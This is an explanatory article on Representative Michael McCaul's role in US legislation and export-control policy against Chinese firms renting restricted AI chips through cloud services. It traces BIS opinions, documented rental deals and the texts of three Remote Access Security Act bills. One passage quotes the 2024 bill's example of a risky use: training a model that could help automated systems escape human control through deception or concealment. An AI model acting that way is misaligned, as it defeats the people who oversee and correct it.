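# Michael McCaul and legislation on Chinese remote cloud access to AI chips

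## How Chinese firms can rent chips they may not buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to hold back the Chinese military. For most of that time the restriction did not cover renting. A company in Shanghai that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could lawfully lease time on the same chips in Jakarta or Osaka and use them over the internet. American officials and legislators call this the remote-access loophole. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule against it until November 2026, and the House has twice passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department clear authority over it.

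Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023 and 2024. The committee has jurisdiction over export controls, so the first version of the bill, which Representative Mike Lawler of New York wrote, had to go through it.

### What the law counts as an export

The chip controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute for "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules under that act, the Export Administration Regulations. Its Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a number and a technical description. An exporter checks the number against the destination, the buyer and the intended use to find out whether it needs a licence. Advanced AI chips come under entry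 3A090, which dates from the first chip controls of October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those controls a year later.

US export controls on chips depend largely on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on sales to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200. It had presumed denial of license applications for these chips, and now reviews them case by case if the seller meets certain conditions. Nvidia's newer and stronger Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

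The licence rules apply to three acts, which the law firm Baker McKenzie lists as export, reexport and in-country transfer. Exporting an item means sending it out of the United States, and reexporting means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country. The item moves or changes hands in all three cases, but a rented chip does neither because it stays in its owner's rack and only data travels.

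### Three opinions on the cloud

BIS worked out this position in advisory opinions, its written answers to companies that ask how the regulations apply to them. When a company asked about cloud computing in October 2008, BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about its customers' nationality. It also did not become an exporter when a foreign customer took away the results of a computation. The customer could not be the exporter either, since the regulations defined an exporter as a person in the United States.

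BIS made exceptions. A provider that sends controlled software or non-public manuals to a customer has exported them. An American provider also needs a licence, even if it ships nothing, when it knows its service will directly assist a missile programme in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

The 2009 letter shows that BIS had already limited remote use of some exported computers. The licence exception under which they were exported barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, "either physically or computationally". BIS held that the limit still applied to such machines in general, but not where a cloud pooled many machines and nobody could tell which one a given user was on.

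The second opinion, which BIS indexes under 11 January 2011 as *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, was narrower. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's country. According to the lawyer DeButts's (2014) summary, BIS held that a cloud company makes no deemed export when foreign IT staff maintain its servers. The ruling concerns employees and bears on renting only because it follows the 2009 view of what a provider does. Industry had accepted that view by then, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) told its readers without qualification that providing cloud computing fell outside US export controls.

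BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to finished programs. A company wanted to offer applications that customers would use on its servers without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, since the foreign user sends data to an American server and receives processed data back, but it acknowledged that technology might cross the border in the exchange. It reached the same conclusion for foreign governments using controlled encryption software this way.

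None of these letters concerns AI chips, and all three are older than ECRA. In them, BIS interprets its own regulations for the facts that particular companies described, and in 2009 it warned that different facts might bring different duties. Still, BIS kept to its interpretation. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the think tank IAPS, cites the three opinions as evidence that BIS does not think it can control cloud services. BIS came closest to a change in 2025, when, according to Baker McKenzie, it issued guidance that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. The guidance resembles the 2009 weapons exception, applied to AI, and did not restrict ordinary commercial renting.

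### How a rental works

Cloud companies sell three kinds of service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents raw computing, such as a server with eight Nvidia chips, and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the customer builds programs or trains models on a system the provider manages. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot, that runs on the provider's computers. As IAPS points out, a company can train an AI model on a managed platform as well as on bare servers, so a control that covered only infrastructure as a service would not stop it from training models.

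An American cloud company can buy chips from Nvidia and install them in a data centre in the United States without an export licence, because the sale is domestic. A Chinese firm can then open an account, often through a reseller, upload its data and code, run the job and download the result, which may be a trained model, while the chips stay in the United States. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole*, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in this way, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal elsewhere.

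Renting from a data centre in a third country involves one more step, because the chips must first be exported there. The best-documented example is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced its supply chain in November 2025, and PC Gamer relays the details. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks, holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat, which had lined up INF Tech as a customer before buying the racks, runs them in Jakarta, and INF Tech uses them remotely. The chips were exported to a non-Chinese buyer in a country for which BIS did not then require a licence, and renting them to INF Tech afterwards did not count as an export.

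BIS could do more to restrict chip rentals abroad than rentals in the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, observes that the agency could have attached conditions on remote use to its chip export licences, but historically did not. It had little power over rentals of chips in American data centres, because there was no export to license. Tan also finds solid evidence that Chinese firms rent chips in third countries, but much less evidence that they do so inside the United States, and suspects that they prefer to rent where Washington has less power to collect intelligence on them.

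Renting is easy to confuse with smuggling, which moves the hardware into China and is illegal. PC Gamer wrote that INF Tech's chips "made their way to China", but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* shows that they are in Jakarta. The Decoder describes a case of smuggling, citing a report by The Information that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had shipped into China from data centres in Southeast Asia.

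Advanced chips need a licence even if a Chinese company buys them through a foreign subsidiary. The requirement dates from November 2023 and covers chips for any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China), wherever the subsidiary itself is. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement still applied. Exporters had begun to doubt this because BIS had folded part of the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025, and then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme.

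The rules therefore treated owning chips differently from using them. A seller needed a licence to supply Blackwell chips to a company that ByteDance had set up in Malaysia. Until November 2026, it generally did not need one to supply the same chips to a Malaysian company that leased them to ByteDance, even if they went into the same building.

### Who rents, and how much

The earliest systematic evidence comes from procurement notices. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, Reuters, August 2024) reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the previous year and found that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University, for instance, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips.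 It bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. McCaul told Reuters that the loophole had concerned him for years.

Not all eleven entities on Reuters' list are confirmed cases of renting restricted chips. Three wanted AI models from Anthropic or OpenAI rather than chips. Zhejiang Lab said it never went through with its purchase, and Reuters could not confirm several others. Amazon disputed the case of a vocational college in Fujian, saying that most of the small contract paid for skills training and the rest involved no restricted chips.

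The biggest request came from a Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each, 4,000 chips in all. Reuters could not establish whose servers they were. They may well have been in China, where Nvidia could lawfully sell the A100 until October 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts those sales at nearly 198,000 chips. Tan counts all eleven entities as customers of clouds in third countries, but the tenders do not show that all of them were.

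The commercial deals are far larger, but most public information about them comes from unnamed sources in the press. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved into AI from marketing services. Benzinga (2025) places the chips in a data centre near Osaka. According to the passage Wccftech quotes, Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell processors, and people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, acting through a third party. Later accounts, including Tan's, attribute all 15,000 to Tencent.

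ByteDance planned to use an even larger cluster in Malaysia, with 36,000 B200 chips (a Blackwell model), according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal.

By the summer of 2026 the issue had reached the White House. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the latest American systems. A senior official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of also accessing them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days BIS's enforcement arm began to list the countries where Chinese firms use such chips remotely, even though the practice was still legal.

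The total amount of computing power that Chinese firms rent is much less certain. In its advice to the Senate on the bill, IAPS estimates that renting adds 60 percent or more to China's other advanced computing in 2026. The figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026), an article in the newsletter The Substrate. King counts in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents draws on rentals that investigative journalists had reported.

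The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, which leaves about 16 million, and then the computing that providers set aside for American AI labs, which leaves about 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone could rent. The main finding is that nobody knows the true figure, though King thinks it is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

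ChinaTalk, another newsletter, estimated a median of 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave each known overseas cluster a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew values at random. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but this is weak support for either, because both depend heavily on what reporters have found.

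The 60 percent is shakier than the 670,000. It implies that China's other advanced computing comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's own tally of the chips China has bought, smuggled or made at home is about 1.8 million, and against that total 670,000 would add 37 percent. (The rental figure also invites confusion with a smuggling estimate of nearly the same size: Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. Those are different chips.)

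Even if Tencent has all of Datasection's chips, the INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance clusters described above come to only about 133,000 H100-equivalents, at ChinaTalk's rate of about 2.5 per B200. That is a fifth of King's lower bound for the total. The rest must come from deals with less public documentation, such as the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which is the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's count.

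ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented pool for large-scale training, because of network delays. This seems to conflict with the Financial Times report, relayed by TechSpot, that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their models in leased data centres in Southeast Asia. The cloud companies could settle much of the question from their own customer records, but when ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers what share of their computing serves firms headquartered in China, none would say.

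## McCaul's warnings and the first House bill, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, nine months after BIS's first chip controls, Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the CLOUD AI Act, a House bill against renting restricted chips to China. He introduced it with Lawler, Rich McCormick of Georgia and Jasmine Crockett of Texas. Rep. Rich McCormick (2023) said it aimed to ensure that China could not remotely use the chips it could not buy. The House referred the bill to McCaul's committee, but he was not among its sponsors.

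The U.S. House's *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have required the Commerce Secretary, within 180 days, to ban American people and companies, and their subsidiaries, from supporting remote use of advanced AI chips by any entity in China or Macau. The ban had two gaps. A Chinese company could still have rented chips through an office in Singapore, because the ban depended on where the customer was. A foreign cloud company could also have kept serving customers in China as long as no American helped. INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, where an Indonesian company owns the chips, would probably have stayed legal.

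Later that month, the leaders of the House select committee on China, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, raised the matter with the Commerce Department, which was about to revise its chip rules. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that they wanted the revision to address Chinese firms that used cloud services to "outsource their advanced computing needs".

### What McCaul asked for in 2023

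McCaul stated his position on cloud computing in a letter that he and Gallagher sent to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, on 6 October 2023. Most of the letter, which appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), concerns the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The two chairmen blamed SMIC's progress on years of lax licensing by BIS. They argued that the officials who wrote and applied export controls were failing, not the controls themselves. They demanded four immediate actions, the third of which was to "Close the Cloud Computing Loophole" by "making the provision of cloud computing a licensable activity".

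McCaul and Gallagher evidently thought BIS could do this on its own. They did not ask for a new law or mention BIS's 2009 opinion that its regulations did not cover such services.

BIS tightened the chip rules later in October but did not require a licence for cloud services. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce’s Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports*, McCaul welcomed the changes and called for vigilance to "prevent circumvention and limit workarounds". He did not mention the cloud, and "workarounds" may not refer to renting, because his letter to Sullivan had used the same word about exports of chips and chipmaking tools and listed cloud computing separately.

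### The review of BIS

In October 2022 McCaul promised a 90-day review of BIS if he became chairman, and he released the result on 7 December 2023. His central finding was that BIS hardly ever refused a licence. According to the full text, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) posted in January, BIS approved nearly 90 percent of applications to export items on the Commerce Control List to China in 2021. Over six months in 2020 and 2021, it approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC. Both companies were on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. BIS also averaged only 55 inspections a year in China, where about 4,000 licences were active.

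McCaul's explanation was that BIS sits inside a department whose job is to promote exports, and he also thought its officials trusted Chinese buyers too much. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the armed forces can draw on any useful technology that a private company acquires. The review recommends that American officials presume every Chinese entity will divert what it gets. Under that presumption, it hardly matters whether a cloud customer is a civilian firm.

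Some of the review's evidence is weaker than it looks. The $100 billion for Huawei and SMIC is the value of what BIS permitted, and licensed exports of controlled items to China were only $1.5 billion in 2021, according to the review itself. The committee's staff also called the requirement to prove wilfulness in criminal prosecutions nearly insurmountable. Baker McKenzie could not see the basis for this, since the Justice Department regularly wins convictions in export cases.

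The review addresses cloud computing only briefly. The staff cited reports that iFlytek and SenseTime, two AI companies on the Entity List, were using cloud providers and rental agreements to access high-end American technology. The staff recommended requiring a licence to provide such services and banning their provision to companies on the Entity List. Under these rules, a Chinese company not on the list could still have rented chips if BIS gave its provider a licence.

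McCaul's press office left this recommendation out of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), and Baker McKenzie left it out of its issue-by-issue summary. In late 2023, renting was a minor part of McCaul's case against BIS, far less prominent than the licences for Huawei and SMIC.

His staff also described BIS as poorly equipped to take on more work. A former official told them that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's tenure, and they quoted a think tank's finding that BIS analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Microsoft Excel. A licence requirement for cloud services would have given these analysts a new class of transaction to check.

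### The know-your-customer proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for American cloud companies. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, Voice of America's reprint of the Reuters investigation into Chinese tenders, summarises the plan. The companies would have had to verify the identities of users of large AI models and tell the government when someone used their services to train a large model capable of "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Commerce Secretary could then have imposed prohibitions on customers.

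This was a lighter measure than the one McCaul wanted, because a provider could have served a Chinese customer without asking permission. The department's stated purpose was to deter cyberattacks, whereas McCaul wanted to stop Chinese firms from evading the chip controls. Still, the measure would have given officials information they did not have about who was renting and for what.

Commerce had not finalised the rule by August 2024, and it seems never to have done so. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* describes a June 2026 House bill that would require know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies. Such a bill would make little sense if those rules were already in force.

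### Lawler's bill in McCaul's committee

On 29 April 2024, the four sponsors of the CLOUD AI Act introduced a different bill, H.R. 8152, this time with Lawler in the lead. It was the first of the two Remote Access Security Acts that the House has passed. It would have amended ECRA to let the government regulate remote access in the same way as exports, without ordering a ban.

As Lawler introduced it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) defined remote access very broadly, as any foreign person's use, over a network, of any item under US jurisdiction that was in a different place from the user. The Commerce Secretary could add other forms of access by regulation. The definition did not require the item to be on the Commerce Control List or the use to be dangerous. Read literally, it covered a Canadian accountant who logged in to an ordinary office computer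 in Ohio, although BIS would still have had to decide to regulate such a case.

McCaul did not cosponsor the bill, but he moved it through his committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Announces HFAC Markup on Various Measures* (2024) lists it among fifteen measures for markup on 16 May. A markup is a session at which a committee amends and approves bills. McCaul chaired the session, and the committee approved the bill by unanimous consent. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152* gives a total of five sponsors, and Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* includes a California Democrat, who must be the one who joined the original four.

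### McCaul's own bill

McCaul's own bill that spring, the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315), dealt with AI models instead of chips. The committee approved it 43 to 3 on 22 May. It would have let BIS control exports of advanced AI systems and restrict American laboratories from working with the Chinese Communist Party. McCaul said it would not affect open-source models, which their makers release for anyone to download.

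McCaul argued for the bill in remarks published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). He compared AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because it "changed everything", including warfare. He said that AI would decide whether the United States remained the leading superpower and that China was already using commercial advances to prepare for a war over Taiwan. The Manhattan Project comparison conveys the size of AI's effect but does not help much with how to control it, since that project was a secret government programme, whereas private companies sell AI to the public.

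McCaul also said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems". In 2023 he had mostly accused BIS of refusing to use the powers it had. For AI models, he now held that Congress first had to grant the authority, which was also the premise of Lawler's bill on renting chips through the cloud.

Controlling AI models and controlling the use of chips are separate tasks. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. A rule against exporting a model therefore works much like older export controls, by trying to keep a file from reaching a foreign buyer. The ENFORCE Act could have stopped an American laboratory from sending its best model to a company in Shanghai, but the company could still have trained a rival model of its own on rented Nvidia chips. Lawler's bill targeted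 such rentals. A cloud company can also close a customer's account at any time, but nobody can recall a model's weights once someone has copied them.

### Microsoft's deal in the Emirati desert

In July 2024 McCaul and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher on the select committee, wrote to Sullivan about Microsoft's announced $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates with past ties to China. They wrote before the second phase of the deal went ahead. The Japan Times (2024) reported that this phase would involve the transfer of export-restricted chips and model weights.

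In their letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024), McCaul and Moolenaar supported the administration's work with companies like Microsoft but wanted an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China and much stronger safeguards for the deal's second phase. They also called for a framework to settle "if, when, how and with whom" the United States shares chips and model weights.

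They did not mention remote access. They worried that the technology might pass to China "directly or indirectly", which could include renting, but the letter is better evidence of McCaul's concern about third countries than of his views on the cloud. The government had leverage when the letter was sent, because officials still had to approve the second phase and could have set conditions on who used the chips.

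McCaul spoke directly about renting in August 2024, when Reuters asked him about its findings on Chinese tenders. "This loophole has been a concern of mine for years," he said, "and we are long overdue to address it." His earliest clear public statement on cloud access appears to be the October 2023 letter, ten months earlier. He had worried about technology sales to China for longer, and in November 2020 he had asked BIS for its licensing decisions on Chinese companies on the Entity List. The remark may accurately describe his private views, but his published statements show a years-long concern only about export controls in general.

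### What the House passed

The House took up Lawler's bill on 9 September 2024, the same week Speaker Mike Johnson brought a package of China bills to the floor. The version printed in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2024) is much narrower than the original. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the two parties had used feedback from the Biden administration after the markup "to appropriately scope the bill".

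The definition of remote access now had three requirements. A foreign person had to be using an item's functions over a network from a different location. The item had to be under US jurisdiction and on the Commerce Control List, but it could be anywhere in the world, so the definition could apply to Nvidia chips in Malaysia as well as in Virginia. The use also had to be one that "may pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

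The bill gives examples of such risks, and three concern the training of AI models. The first is a model that could make it substantially easier for experts or non-experts to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a model that could enable cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets. The third is a model that could help automated systems escape human control through deception or concealment. The bill also names remote use of hacking tools and of quantum computers that could threaten security.

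The examples follow the words "such as", so BIS could have acted on other risks too. But the condition would have left renting and buying under different tests. A Chinese retailer that wants to buy a Blackwell chip needs a licence because of the chip's power and the buyer's nationality, even if it only wants to forecast sales. If the same retailer had rented the chip, the rental would have counted as remote access only if the use might be seriously dangerous. The danger is also hard to judge in advance, because a customer rents the chips before the model exists. BIS would probably have had to rely on indirect signs, such as the amount of computing or the customer's identity.

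The bill would have added remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government control, and to the act's sections on licensing and penalties. BIS would then have had to write a rule on which items and customers needed licences, and decide whether to grant them. Even a rental that met every condition would therefore not have become illegal when the bill became law.

Lawler accurately told the House that his bill would bring remote access under Commerce's authority. He then said that once it became law all exports of chips, "including through the cloud, will be prohibited", but the bill's text contains no such ban. The CLOUD AI Act, which he had also sponsored, would have come closer to one.

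McCaul's review gives reason to doubt that BIS would have used the new power quickly. ECRA had required BIS since 2018 to identify "foundational" technologies that needed controls, and the review found that it had identified none in five years. The case for granting the authority anyway depends on BIS acting. It could then adjust its rules as chips and business practices change, while Congress would have to amend a fixed ban.

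The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) seems to have assumed that BIS would use the power. In *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024), which covers the version the committee approved in May, CBO estimated that the bill would cost the government $8 million through 2029. It also found that the costs to private companies would exceed the legal threshold for a federal mandate, which would be hard to explain if BIS left the power unused.

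Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, managed the debate for the majority. Lawler thanked "Chairman McCaul" and the rest of the committee for passing the bill, but McCaul does not speak in the printed record. The committee had acted by unanimous consent and the House approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no recorded vote by McCaul at either stage.

The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The American Spectator's *Close the AI Cloud Loophole*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, said that week that it had made little progress there. Open States shows no further action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

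## The second House bill and the Senate version, 2025 to 2026

Lawler introduced a new Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, on 7 April 2025. By then Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as president, and Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had succeeded McCaul as chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. McCaul stayed on as a member. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

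The Diffusion Rule was the closest the Biden administration came to controlling chip rentals. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, which let BIS set conditions for companies that ran data centres abroad, but it did not treat a rental as an export. It also created a control list entry, 4E091, which IAPS describes as covering the weights of certain closed AI models. If a Chinese company had rented chips in Virginia and trained a model that met the entry's threshold, sending the finished weights to Shanghai would have required a licence. The entry would not have stopped the company from renting the chips for smaller jobs.

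Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the House in January 2026 that Biden had used the rule to take "steps to prevent the remote access of U.S. chips". He admitted that the rule was not perfect but complained that President Trump had removed it without replacing it, leaving no clear safeguard against remote use.

### Committee and floor

The new bill began with eleven sponsors, six Republicans and five Democrats. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, names Jasmine Crockett as Lawler's co-lead and lists Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi of the select committee among the other sponsors. McCaul is not on that list or among the later cosponsors on FastDemocracy, a bill tracker.

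The committee approved the bill 51 to 0 on 9 April, two days after Lawler introduced it. The tally alone does not show whether McCaul was one of the 51. The full House voted on the bill nine months later.

On 12 January 2026 Lawler moved to pass the bill under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Record shows four speakers, all in favour. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who had held a hearing on export-control loopholes in November 2025, argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Lawler said the bill gave the Commerce Department authority to regulate access through the cloud, which was more accurate than his 2024 claim that its predecessor would prohibit such access. Amo wanted the bill to push a reluctant administration into acting.

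The House passed it that evening by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting. Democrats voted 202 to 0 in favour and Republicans 167 to 22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026).

None of the 22 opponents spoke in the debate, and none seems to have explained the vote publicly. They included Thomas Massie of Kentucky, Chip Roy of Texas and Scott Perry of Pennsylvania. According to the roll calls in the Congressional Record (2026), 20 of the 22 also voted against the next bill that evening, which renewed trade preferences for African countries. Many of them may simply resist bills that party leaders bring up under the fast procedure. That would not explain the votes of the other two, Aaron Bean of Florida and Barry Moore of Alabama, who supported the Africa bill.

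### McCaul since 2025

McCaul voted yes. It was his first recorded floor vote on a Remote Access Security Act, because the House had passed the 2024 bill by voice vote. He did not speak in the debate.

McCaul's public remarks since then have been about selling chips. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump announced Nvidia could sell its H200 to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. BIS eased its licensing policy for such chips in January, the same month the House voted to control chip rentals. McCaul said, "You cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China." BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* notes that he did not mention the H200 and counts him among the Republicans who stopped short of condemning the new policy.

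By December 2026 McCaul was much blunter. Two House committees had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors, and Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China. Mast said the testimony showed "willful blindness" about national security, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). McCaul called Nvidia's sales to China "borderline treason and espionage" and said the big issue was how much damage the sale of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips had done, according to KPRC AM 950's *McCaul Calls Chip Sales To China Borderline Treason* (2026), which cites The Hill. On 3 December he joined three other Republicans on a television panel that criticised the administration's handling of those sales, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia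 and National Security* (2026).

McCaul seems to have said nothing in public about cloud access since he spoke to Reuters in August 2024. Others raised it during the Nvidia affair. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote in November 2026 that he had warned the administration about China obtaining chips "through both smuggling and remote access" (Talking Points Memo, *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, 2026). McCaul's silence is consistent with his 2023 review of BIS, in which renting was a minor issue compared with licensed sales. He announced in September 2025 that he would not run again, so he is due to leave Congress in January 2027.

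### Three definitions of remote access

Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican (no relation to House cosponsor Rich McCormick), introduced the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025 with Cotton and two Democrats, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Chris Coons of Delaware. Like both House bills, it would amend ECRA to cover remote access. The three bills differ mainly in how they define remote access, which determines what BIS could regulate.

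| | First House bill, as passed in 2024 | Second House bill, as passed in 2026 | Senate bill, as introduced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | On the Commerce Control List | Any item under ECRA's jurisdiction, listed or not | On the Commerce Control List |
| Foreign persons | Any | Any | Those tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Cloud services | Any network connection | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
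| Finding of risk | Use "may pose" a serious risk | Commerce determines that use "could pose" a serious risk | Commerce determines that use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| State of mind | Not specified | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Not specified |
| Expiry | None | None | Ten years after enactment |

The second House bill undid much of the narrowing that the House had accepted in 2024. It no longer limits controls to items on the Commerce Control List or gives examples of dangerous uses. An ordinary office computer could again be subject to control, although Commerce would first have to determine that using it could pose a serious risk. An earlier version was broader still and, according to the summary on Congress Docket, a legislative tracker, would have let Commerce add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House did not pass that provision.

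Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, told the House that its bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and he gave three examples of high-risk uses. The text the House passed gives no examples and has no country limit, so BIS could also regulate access by a company in France. Baumgartner appears to have been reading a description of the Senate bill, which includes both a country limit and examples. His speech closely follows *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Dave McCormick's office, including its example of a Chinese firm renting chips in an overseas data centre.

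The Senate bill defines foreign persons more carefully, covering the governments of the named countries, entities located or headquartered there, and any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. ByteDance could not avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. However, unlike the House bill, it applies only if the user is outside the United States, so it would not cover the same subsidiary's staff if they logged in from an office in California.

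BIS can already fine companies for export violations they did not intend, without proving negligence, so the word "negligent" makes the House bill look more severe than it is. Read strictly, the bill's list of mental states might narrow the new control by leaving out wholly innocent access. The bill also does not change the standard for criminal liability. The definition creates a harder problem by applying "negligent" to access "by a foreign person", which means the customer, when the party most likely to be careless is a cloud provider that does not check who its customer is.

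The Senate bill sets a stricter test of risk. The House bill's "could pose" lets Commerce act on a forecast, while the Senate's "has demonstrated" seems to require evidence that some use of the item has already been dangerous. That evidence would be hard to produce for a new chip or an untrained model. However, because the finding concerns "the use of the item", Commerce might be able to cite one dangerous model trained on Blackwell chips and then require licences for every covered customer who wanted to rent them. McCormick's press release supports this looser reading, since it says only that Commerce could require a licence if it found remote access to be a risk. On either reading, a provider would have more grounds to challenge a licence requirement under the Senate bill.

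Both bills would require Commerce to keep Congress informed about planned regulations, but neither would give Congress a veto. The Senate bill includes more oversight of the new power. Within a year, Commerce would have to hold a roundtable with industry and then report publicly on compliance costs, privacy and the speed of licensing. The authority would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

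### Training a model and querying one

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai trains a model on a managed platform. It uploads its data and code, and the provider's software spreads the work over several thousand Blackwell chips in Osaka. The laboratory never controls a server directly. Both House bills would let BIS regulate this use if it met their tests of risk, because a foreign person is using a controlled chip over a network. The Senate bill would not cover it, whatever the risk, because the service is platform as a service. If the laboratory rented the bare servers and installed its own software, the Senate bill would apply, even though the chips and the finished model might be the same.

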